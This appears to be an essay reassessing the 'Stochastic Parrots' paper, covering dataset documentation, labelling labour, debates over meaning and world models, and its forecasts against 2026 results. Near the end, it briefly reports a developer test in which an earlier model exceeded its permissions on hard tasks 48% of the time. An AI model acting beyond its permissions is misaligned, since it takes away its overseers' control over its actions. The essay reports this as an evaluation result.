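A buyer who reads this sheet can see that a high score on the dataset is little indication of how well the software performs on Black women. *Gender Shades* exposed this kind of gap in commercial products. The sheet doesn't improve the software, and its authors warn that it doesn't prove the answers are true. They chose this dataset partly because its makers had documented it unusually well, but some of the answers are still "unknown".

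Gebru and colleagues also tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones. They acknowledge that a datasheet takes time and can expose a company to legal risk. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme, because companies often have the most reason to withhold the answers that would be most useful to outsiders.

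Datasheets caught on as a format. Microsoft, Google and IBM were testing them internally by 2020, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats them as an established standard that needs only a few more questions about security. But an established standard isn't always followed, and Gebru was still complaining of poor documentation in 2026.

The C4 audit is a partial counterexample to documentation debt. Dodge and colleagues documented 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) after the fact, and learned a good deal. But they worked with totals and samples. Reading all 365 million pages at a minute each would take about 3,000 people a full working year. They could not find out who had written most of the pages. They thought C4 was likely to contain personal information and copyrighted text, but left it to others to measure how much. They could do the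 audit because Google had published the scripts for recreating C4. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle to auditing it than size was.

The effect of requiring datasets to be "thoroughly" documented depends on what counts as thorough. If summary statistics are enough, developers could meet the requirement even for very large datasets. If everyone in the data must have been asked for consent, hardly any text scraped from the web would qualify, and Gebru and colleagues say that scraping often leaves no way to ask. The stricter rule would have prevented GPT-3 and probably everything built the same way. Whether that loss would be acceptable depends on how useful such models are, so the case for the remedy depends more on capability than the complaint behind it does.

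Documentation also affects how much anyone can trust claims about capability. The audit found test material in C4, including almost a quarter of the reference answers for one summarisation test. A model trained on an answer can reproduce it, and outsiders who cannot inspect the training data have trouble telling whether it did.

### The people who do the work

The 2021 paper barely mentions the workers who label data, and Bender told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026 that this was its largest omission. The omission is understandable because the models of the time learned mainly by predicting raw text, which needs no labels. Chatbots made the work harder to overlook, because their developers also pay people to write sample answers, rank a model's replies and mark offensive material so that filters can recognise it.

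Gebru had raised the issue earlier in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which includes questions about who collected the data and how much any crowdworkers were paid. The paper's example datasheet, for Labeled Faces in the Wild, does not give the pay of the workers who labelled the images for age, sex and race. They were hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and three of them labelled each image, making nearly 40,000 sets of judgements in total.

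Gebru returned to the subject in 2022 with Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli. Journalists have since covered this work in the places where companies buy it cheaply. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on gig workers in East Africa who label data for a company called Appen. She was interviewed about her investigation in March 2026 on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), the podcast Bender presents with Alex Hanna of Gebru's institute.

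The case for paying data labellers properly depends about as little on forecasts of capability as any argument in the debate. Someone who spends a day labelling violent images for very little money is badly off however capable the resulting model is. Capability does affect how much of this work there will be, since a model that can label data itself may eliminate the job, ending both the bad conditions and the wage.

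Writers and artists also supply labour, usually without knowing it. In *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview with Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), an interviewer compares AI to a laundromat. Bender agrees with the comparison because once a company has mixed everything together, it "stops being individual people's creative work and becomes a data set". She recalls a presentation by the US Department of Homeland Security about protecting intellectual property in AI. The officials meant the companies' trained models, not the work of the people whose data the companies had scraped.

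### Is size the problem?

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language processing, agreed with most of the 2021 Stochastic Parrots paper but thought the question in its title was the wrong one. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that "not a single criticism" in the paper was really about model size. A small model can also learn from bad data, and can be just as racist and hard to interpret. He worried that people would conclude small models were safe.

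Much of the evidence on data suggests that ethical criticism of AI can be separated from forecasts of its capability. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, and Switch-C, with about 140 times as many, were both trained on C4, a dataset filtered with a list of blocked words. The pages that the filter removed were therefore missing for both models, and it would have removed the same kinds of page from a dataset a hundredth the size. BERT, a much smaller model, associated phrases about disabled people with negative words.

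Gebru replied on social media that "size" in the paper also referred to the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset isn't automatically a good one. If someone managed to collect a huge amount of high-quality text, he saw no reason to expect it to be worse than a small amount.

A team with a fixed budget can check a small collection closely or a large one superficially. If it keeps choosing the large one, it builds up documentation debt. Data size therefore matters because larger collections are more expensive to check. Model size also matters directly in at least one case, which is privacy. Bender and colleagues cite research showing that people can extract personal information from a language model's training data, and that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller ones. Goldberg is right about bias, but he overlooked this privacy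 risk when he wrote that size had "nothing to do with it".

His other objection was political. He read the authors as wanting models to reflect the world as they think it should be, and he thought it at least as reasonable for a model to reflect language as people use it. A program trained on text without slurs can't recognise one in a text it is supposed to moderate, and novelists and rappers use words that a company would not want in a customer-service chatbot. He preferred to control such language in the finished application, case by case.

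The two sides are closer on blocked words, though, than Goldberg suggests. Bender and colleagues had complained that the C4 list would remove text in which people reclaim slurs, and the researchers who audited C4 recommend against using such lists at all. It is harder to say what "language as people actually use it" would mean for a dataset from the web. A reader who commented under Goldberg's piece credited Bender with the observation that web text isn't a natural sample of how people use language. Google's patent search contributes more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 come from offices that require a language other than English, and Google machine-translates those into English.

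## What the phrase "stochastic parrot" says about understanding

The 2021 paper's most famous criticism applies to language models however well their training text is chosen. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, following statistics about how they combine "but without any reference to meaning". They call such a system "a stochastic parrot".

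"Stochastic" is the less controversial word, since chatbots do pick their words partly by chance. "Parrot" implies that the system produces words without knowing what they mean. The 2021 paper argues this only briefly because Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, had published the full argument the year before.

### The argument and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that someone can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. When someone says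 "Open the window", the intent concerns a window, and a listener who cannot connect the words to one has not understood. The argument then runs:

1. Meaning links linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Nothing in form alone allows a learner to work out that link.
4. So a language model does not learn meaning, and does not understand the text it reads or writes.

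If the argument's premises are true, its conclusion holds for every future system that learns only by predicting text, however large the model or the amount of text, so it seems independent of any forecast. It does not extend to all machines, because Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other information.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

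O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B often replied to similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would notice the deception if she survived.

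When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help with a bear, it produced, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give sensible advice, since the web contains plenty of text about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help, and replied that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. They were assuming that a learner without meaning can only memorise.

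The story therefore supports two conclusions, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is that O has not learned meaning. The second is a prediction that his use of language will sooner or later go wrong in a way that B's would not.

### Meaning as a web of concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that meaning depends on a link to objects. The word "justice" is meaningful, though nobody can point to justice. People can point to a postage stamp, but they would still recognise stamps that were made of glass or tracked entirely online, because what matters is that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

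Text contains much information about relations between concepts. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers cannot tell what meanings a model has from its training data or its design, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe two studies. In one, models trained only on text arranged colour words internally in a way that resembled how people perceive colours. In the other, researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a small world written out as text. It could then apply direction words it had no examples for, even after the researchers rotated the world, but it failed when they scrambled the directions. GPT-3 had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to match each word to its direction.

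Bender and Koller would call this a useful reflection of meaning, not meaning itself. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) develop the point using the word "and", which should be the easiest case for conceptual role theory because it refers to no object. A statement of the form "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. An electrical component called an AND gate follows the same pattern, giving a high voltage only if both inputs are high, but it doesn't state anything. They argue that following the pattern of "and" is not enough to mean "and" unless the parts it joins already mean something.

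The objection works against anyone who thinks meaning is only structure, but Piantadosi and Hill claim less. They treat reference to objects as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and absent for others, and they agree that the octopus lacks part of what people know about coconuts. The remaining disagreement is over whether the part it has should be called "meaning". In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

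### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words need a connection to the world, but argue that text already has one. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to the right man even though his only substantial belief about that man is wrong. Other people connect Luke's word to Peano, from the writer Luke read back to those who knew Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody.

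A model's training data is like what Luke read and unlike the ants' trail, because it consists of forms that people have used to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen say that whether the model inherits those references depends on whether it counts as a member of the community of speakers, and they leave that question open.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model's words do not refer to things as a speaker's words do, because speakers have intentions. If someone reports that a bat is stuck in the window, "bat" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment depending on which the speaker has in mind. In their view a model has nothing in mind, so its "bat" refers to neither. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention needed may be no more than an implicit aim to use words as others do, and that we should not demand more of a model than of a child.

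Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they have not shown that models understand. They ask whether a learner's words refer at all, and they acknowledge that this differs from Bender and Koller's question of whether a learner can discover what words refer to. A speaker can refer to someone he knows almost nothing about, as Luke does with Peano.

### Learning from more than text

The premise that a model learns only from form was accurate for GPT-3 but no longer describes the leading systems. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and observed that it could not count the jumping dogs in a picture. Developers now train models on images paired with text, which provides that connection. Bender conceded in 2026 that such models may meet her definition of meaning, though only thinly. Her qualification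 seems fair, because van Duijn and colleagues report that these models had trouble even with "left of" and "under" in 2023, and that many of their problems persist in a recent large study.

Training on rewards is a bigger problem for the premise. Bender and Koller used the programming language Java as a second example, defining a program's meaning as the function that turns its inputs into its outputs. They argued that a model that had read only source code could not learn what any program does when it runs. Colleagues objected that public code includes tests that give the expected output for particular inputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could use these tests to learn what Java means, if its developers had equipped it to do so.

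Developers have since done much the same on a large scale. They have a model write a program, run the program against tests, and adjust the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. By Bender and Koller's definition, that gives the model a way to learn the meaning of code. Bender and Koller also count computer file systems among the things outside language that words can be about. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an AI agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it, and so gets feedback from outside language on its use of "delete". They add that this feedback mostly reaches the model as text and changes its parameters only if developers later train on it.

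The workers who rank chatbots' replies contribute something similar. Their rankings record whether a reply did what a person wanted, and Bender and Koller had suggested that conversations labeled by whether they succeeded might provide information about meaning.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that this applies to only part of the vocabulary. Pictures help with "rope", and running code helps with "loop", but a model still learns about "grief" or "inflation" mostly from text. For current systems, the argument's conclusion now holds more strongly for some words than for others.

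### A board inside the model

Researchers can partly test the remaining premise, that form alone is not enough. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did so with Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between two of their own. They trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. They did not give the network the rules or a picture of the board, and at the start the sixty squares were unrelated symbols.

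After training, the network's top move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising could not explain this. The team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on games with any opening was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network, using a probe, a small program trained to predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for the same method on an untrained network. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc as having changed colour, then checked which moves the network predicted.

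Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. In positions that no legal game could reach, and so could not have been in the training data, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network was evidently using an internal board to choose its moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this board was simpler than it had seemed. Li's team had needed a fairly complex probe because they were looking for black and white discs. The network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, and once Nanda and colleagues looked for that, a much simpler probe worked better:

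| Network | Probe | What the probe looks for | Squares read correctly, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Simple | Mine, yours or empty | 37% |
| Trained | Simple | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Trained | Complex | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Trained | Simple | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

But late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses shortcuts when few squares are empty.

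Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a network with half as many layers and far fewer parts responds to edits of its board about as well as the original. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises probes because they can pick up accidental correlations. It tests seven families of models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, with another method and concludes that this method gives more direct evidence that the models learn the board.

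Othello is much simpler than English, but researchers at Anthropic found something comparable in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. They traced its internal features as it wrote rhyming couplets. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or substituted another, the second line changed to fit. The evidence comes from the model's own developer, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that outsiders may find such work hard to replicate, but "haphazardly" is still a poor description of a system that selects a rhyme in advance.

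None of this refutes the premise as Bender and Koller meant it, because nothing in the Othello network connects its sixty symbols to discs on a table. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same point about English by imagining a people whose sentences match ours exactly but mean very different things. A model trained on their text would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours, so text may well not determine what its words refer to. The experiments do refute a stronger belief often held alongside the premise, that a system trained on form can learn only which symbols tend to follow which.

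### Accurate predictions, wrong law

Piantadosi and Hill support their view with an analogy from physics. Someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. A learner might likewise recover human concepts from the text those concepts produced. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment very close to this analogy.

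Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets until it could predict future positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet, which is easy for anyone who knows Newton's law. The model's answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each part of the data. They concluded that it had learned "piecemeal heuristics", or separate rules of thumb, instead of one compact theory. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure occurred even with a model the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of data. That paper also examines the cause, and its subtitle points to "inductive biases", a system's built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

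An earlier study by Vafa's group shows how such a failure can hurt a model's performance. The researchers trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it was full of impossible streets and flyovers, and the models' performance collapsed when a ride included an unusual detour.

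The same study helps explain why the Othello result was different. An Othello model trained on random games passed the researchers' tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did not. Random play reaches every kind of position, but expert players keep to sensible moves, as taxi drivers keep to sensible routes. Van Duijn and colleagues infer that a model recovers the structure of the world only as far as its data forces it to. People write about the parts of the world they find interesting, so a language model probably has something closer to a collection of incomplete, partly inconsistent descriptions of the world than to a single coherent one.

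Tests on language models are consistent with this. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. Of these studies, the planet experiment is the best evidence for the parrot view, because it shows that accurate prediction does not prove a grasp of the underlying process. But it tested one model trained only on orbits, so it cannot show that every system that predicts well has failed to learn the underlying process.

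### Description or hypothesis?

Bender replied in 2026 that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. On that reading, the phrase describes how a language model works, and experiments on Othello or rhyming couplets can't refute it.

The sentence that introduces the phrase fits this reading, apart from the word "haphazardly", but the text around it does not. The 2021 paper asserts that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models perform tests of understanding, and adds that careful changes to the test data can show this. Its evidence was experimental. On one test of reasoning about arguments, a version of Google's BERT did surprisingly well until researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated, and then its score fell to chance. On another test, designed to defeat simple shortcuts, BERT did significantly worse than chance.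 Those results could have been different, so the claim that rests on them is empirical.

The paper also denies that a language model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". The Othello researchers tested almost the same claim on a small network and found that it did have such a model, at least of its board. Bender and colleagues based their denial on the theoretical point that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a good reason to doubt that a language model has communicative intentions, but it doesn't rule out an internal model of whatever the text describes.

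Bender's 2026 reading is easier to defend than the 2021 wording, but it supports fewer conclusions, because a description that fits every language model by definition can't be used to predict how well a particular one will perform. The paper's introduction has the same problem when it states that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". That is a limit only if someone can name tasks that don't fit the description, and it rules nothing out if any task a model masters is afterwards said to fit.

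### Construction, understanding and ability

Arguments about whether language models are "stochastic parrots" tend to mix three claims that need different evidence. The first is about how a developer built the model, which can be checked against records of the training data and of what the training rewarded. The second is about whether the model understands, which depends partly on experiments and partly on which definition of understanding one accepts. The third is about what the model can do, which people find out by giving it tasks.

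Critics often reason as if a system built to predict words could do nothing that requires knowledge, while enthusiasts infer a mind from impressive answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". He offered no evidence about how these systems are built or whether they understand, but he had a fair point that if the label fitted people too, it would set no useful limit on ability.

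A system's lack of understanding does not settle what it can do, and Bender and Koller come close to conceding this. They discuss translation systems trained only on separate collections of text in two languages. If such a system ever matched the accuracy of ordinary machine translation, they write, then accurate translation would not require understanding. They were willing to give up the link between understanding and ability to keep their definition of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further, holding that everything a chatbot writes is meaningless but that people can still gain knowledge from it. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that bats can, they can learn this fact by treating the words as if a competent speaker had written them.

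The inference fails in the other direction too. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's words might refer even if the model gets the facts badly wrong, as Luke does about Peano, so a system can be useless despite having a link to the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account allows for a useful system without such a link.

Understanding does affect ability if it means having a single coherent model of a subject rather than a collection of rules of thumb. A system without such a model is likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, as the taxi models did on detours. But researchers can test for this kind of understanding, and the results may differ between subjects and change with the next model, so the argument from form cannot establish them in advance.

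People who accept the label can therefore disagree about almost every practical question. *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that the phrase describes language models nearly perfectly, that the models are obviously useful to millions of people, and that schools should keep them out because students find them so useful for avoiding effort. Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected to being called AI skeptics and to how the essay characterised their paper, among other things. The essay still shows that the parrot label need not imply that the technology fails.

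The 2021 paper contains a criticism that does not depend on models failing or on a theory of meaning. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues explain why steering a model's output towards a chosen style or topic is different from having something to communicate. They suggest that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. A company can accept or refuse that responsibility regardless of how accurate the model is or whether it understands anything.

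## The paper's claims about capability, checked against results since 2021

Bender and colleagues wrote about ethics, but any warning about ever larger language models has to assume something about what those models will do. Seven of their assumptions are specific enough to compare with later events. Some are about ability, and others are about what models cost or where their output ends up. Three are hedged with "likely" or "might", one of them in a footnote. Checking all seven requires an account of what AI systems could do by the end of 2026.

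### Capability in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's language model. In an announcement quoted in Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he had set the direction, combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and had guided the work to a comparable situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

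The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis exactly as experts had earlier stated it in Lean's standard library, and several separately written checking programs accepted the proof. Sutherland, at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules passed.

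Gebru's complaint to *Scientific American* that AI researchers test models on data the models were trained on can't apply here, because no proof existed for a model to memorise. Accurate assessments can also go out of date quickly. About three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis.

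Scores on standard tests have risen just as fast. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that all earlier models had failed.

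Other results are more mixed. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the same model trailed a rival from Anthropic at programming. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, its score depended heavily on the software that connected it to the task. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9% with another (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

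In medicine, Microsoft tested a system that imitates a panel of doctors by asking questions, ordering tests and debating the possibilities before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on the results. On 304 very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time. According to iNews24's *Better Than a Doctor* (2026), a Korean news report, generalist physicians were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

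The report also relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases this hard. The test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out.

Besides solving hard problems, a system needs to get easy things right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked every model each question six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

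| Model | Right on one try | Right sixteen times out of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, it would get a question right on all sixteen tries only about 70% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

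### The seven forecasts

| Section of the paper | Forecast | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language models succeed only at tasks open to manipulating linguistic form | Undecided | The Riemann proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified is itself a feat of manipulating form |
| 3 | Running models may cost far more than training them | Undecided | Elsworth and colleagues (2025) measured the energy of prompts but not of training |
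| 4.2 | Even large companies probably cannot fully retrain models often enough to keep up with social change | Not borne out | Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out within about four months |
| 5 | Beating language tests may bring the field no nearer to general language understanding | Not borne out, as a forecast about technology | The 2026 results in mathematics and medicine |
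| 6.2 | Text written by models will enter later training sets | Borne out | Developers now train models on model-written text, and much more of it is public |
| 6.2 | Larger models leak more of their training data | Undecided for current products | Outsiders lack the information to test it |
| Note 26 | Automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones | Undecided | Gebru (2026) says that OpenAI's Whisper has invented whole passages |

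Both failed forecasts underestimated the developers. Bender and colleagues expected computing costs to rule out frequent retraining. But according to Kuai Keji's *OpenAI's Strongest Ever* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. A company can also release a new model by adjusting an existing one, and companies seldom explain which they have done, so full retraining happens less often than the sixteen releases in four months suggest. Still, cost has not stopped the largest companies from retraining from scratch on newer text.

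The other failure is more important for the paper's argument. In section 5, Bender and colleagues doubted "from the perspective of work on language technology" that the effort spent on beating tests was leading towards general systems. This was reasonable in 2021, because earlier experiments had shown that BERT owed some of its success on such tests to accidental clues. But developers kept enlarging the same kind of network, added images and training on rewards, and produced systems that take plain instructions in mathematics, programming and medicine. As technology, these systems are far more general than BERT, though whether they understand anything is a separate dispute.

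The same section also includes a warning that other research would go undone while everyone worked on large models. Gebru repeated the warning in Democracy Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026), where she asks what is lost by "shutting out all other possible futures". The success of large models doesn't settle her question, because nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, but it does raise the standard that an alternative has to meet.

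The section 1 claim can still be defended, but it gives very little guidance on what to expect from language models. Few tasks are as purely formal as a Lean proof, since the checking program applies rules to symbols without understanding what a prime number is. A defender could say that a system that only manipulates form should be able to produce the Riemann proof. But hardly anyone who read in 2021 that language models were limited to manipulating form would have concluded that they might settle the Riemann hypothesis.

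Whether running a model uses more energy than training it depends on figures that companies don't publish. Training GPT-3 took as much electricity as 5.4 billion of Google's median prompts from 2025, and a service that answers a billion prompts a day would pass that total within a week. But training has grown too. If 100,000 chips each drew one kilowatt for three months, they would use 216 gigawatt-hours, as much as 900 billion median prompts, and the same service would take about two and a half years to use that much. Long reasoning and video use far more energy per request, which could shorten that to a few months. Bender and colleagues wrote only that running a model "might" use more energy than training it, and it is hard to see what could have proved them wrong.

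"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was right that models' output would be used to train later models. Developers now do this deliberately when they train a model on its own successful attempts at a task. It probably also happens by accident, because so much model-written text is public. Claude's 17 million lines are online, and OpenAI released hundreds of AI-driven solutions to open mathematical questions in October 2026. Bender and colleagues worried that each generation of models would pick up prejudice from the last and amplify it. Proofs that have passed a checker don't carry that risk, but the concern still applies to ordinary web text, which has no checker.

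The forecast about leaks came from an experiment on GPT-2, and in 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in a family of openly published models. Repeating the test on a leading commercial model would require knowing its size and its training text, and developers rarely disclose either. Safeguards may also block some leaks without reducing what the model has memorised.

The forecast about captions is that something "likely may never" happen, so it can be refuted only if that thing happens. The footnote also sets a demanding standard, since some deaf people prefer human captions combined with a sign-language interpreter. Consistency matters more than average accuracy in captions for deaf viewers, because they often can't tell when a caption is invented, while a hearing viewer may notice.

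### A proof that nobody understands

Some mathematicians and philosophers were unimpressed by the Riemann proof, though they did not think it contained a mistake. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who reads one learns why the theorem holds, and can in principle check the reasoning without trusting anybody. A formal proof makes every inference explicit so that a machine can check it, but a human reader can learn almost nothing from this one.

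They have a good case. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version would be 60,000 pages long. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke, and he admitted that most of the proof was probably unnecessary.

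De Toffoli and Duede's objection is about what mathematicians should value in a proof, and someone can accept all of it and still count the Riemann hypothesis as proved. A forecaster who doubted before November 2026 that AI could prove it would have been wrong, even if people learned little from the proof. The objection can therefore be separated from forecasts in one respect. If the purpose of mathematics is understanding, a machine that settles ten more conjectures in the same way has not served that purpose any better.

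The ethical criticism stops being separable from forecasts of capability if it becomes a prediction that AI cannot supply the understanding. Explaining a proof is also a capability, and models may get better at it. Landymore reports that Alpöge made this proof long on purpose, so its length is little evidence of how short a readable version could be.

Yates (2026) overgeneralises in the opposite direction. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, he expects people to remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". One proof, found with a specialist choosing the approach, is weak evidence for such a general claim.

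### "Faulty, unreliable systems"

Gebru spoke of "faulty, unreliable systems" on Democracy Now! seven weeks before the Riemann proof, and the proof does not contradict her. The proof checker Lean rejects every invalid step, so Claude could fail any number of times without making the final proof wrong. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement has no such checker and cannot tell from the answer whether it is right.

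Some of the 2026 evidence supports her critique. The small, cheap models in the table of easy questions gave wrong answers a quarter to a third of the time, and companies sell such models for high-volume use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, which is a serious fault by the developer's own account. The same page reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra, so criticism based on the older figure would have been out of date within one release.

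For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had discarded any question that fewer than three of four volunteers could answer. The best models do better than that on one try. Nobody put the same questions to the volunteers repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

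Calling a system "unreliable" therefore requires a comparison. Microsoft's system got about 50 of the 304 hard cases wrong, while doctors with reference books got nearly two-thirds of them wrong. The system might compare poorly with a team of specialists. To support her description, Gebru would need to compare current products' error rates on the jobs people give them with the error rates of whatever those people would otherwise use. Her example of invented speech in Whisper is a real failure, but Whisper dates from 2022, and one transcript isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

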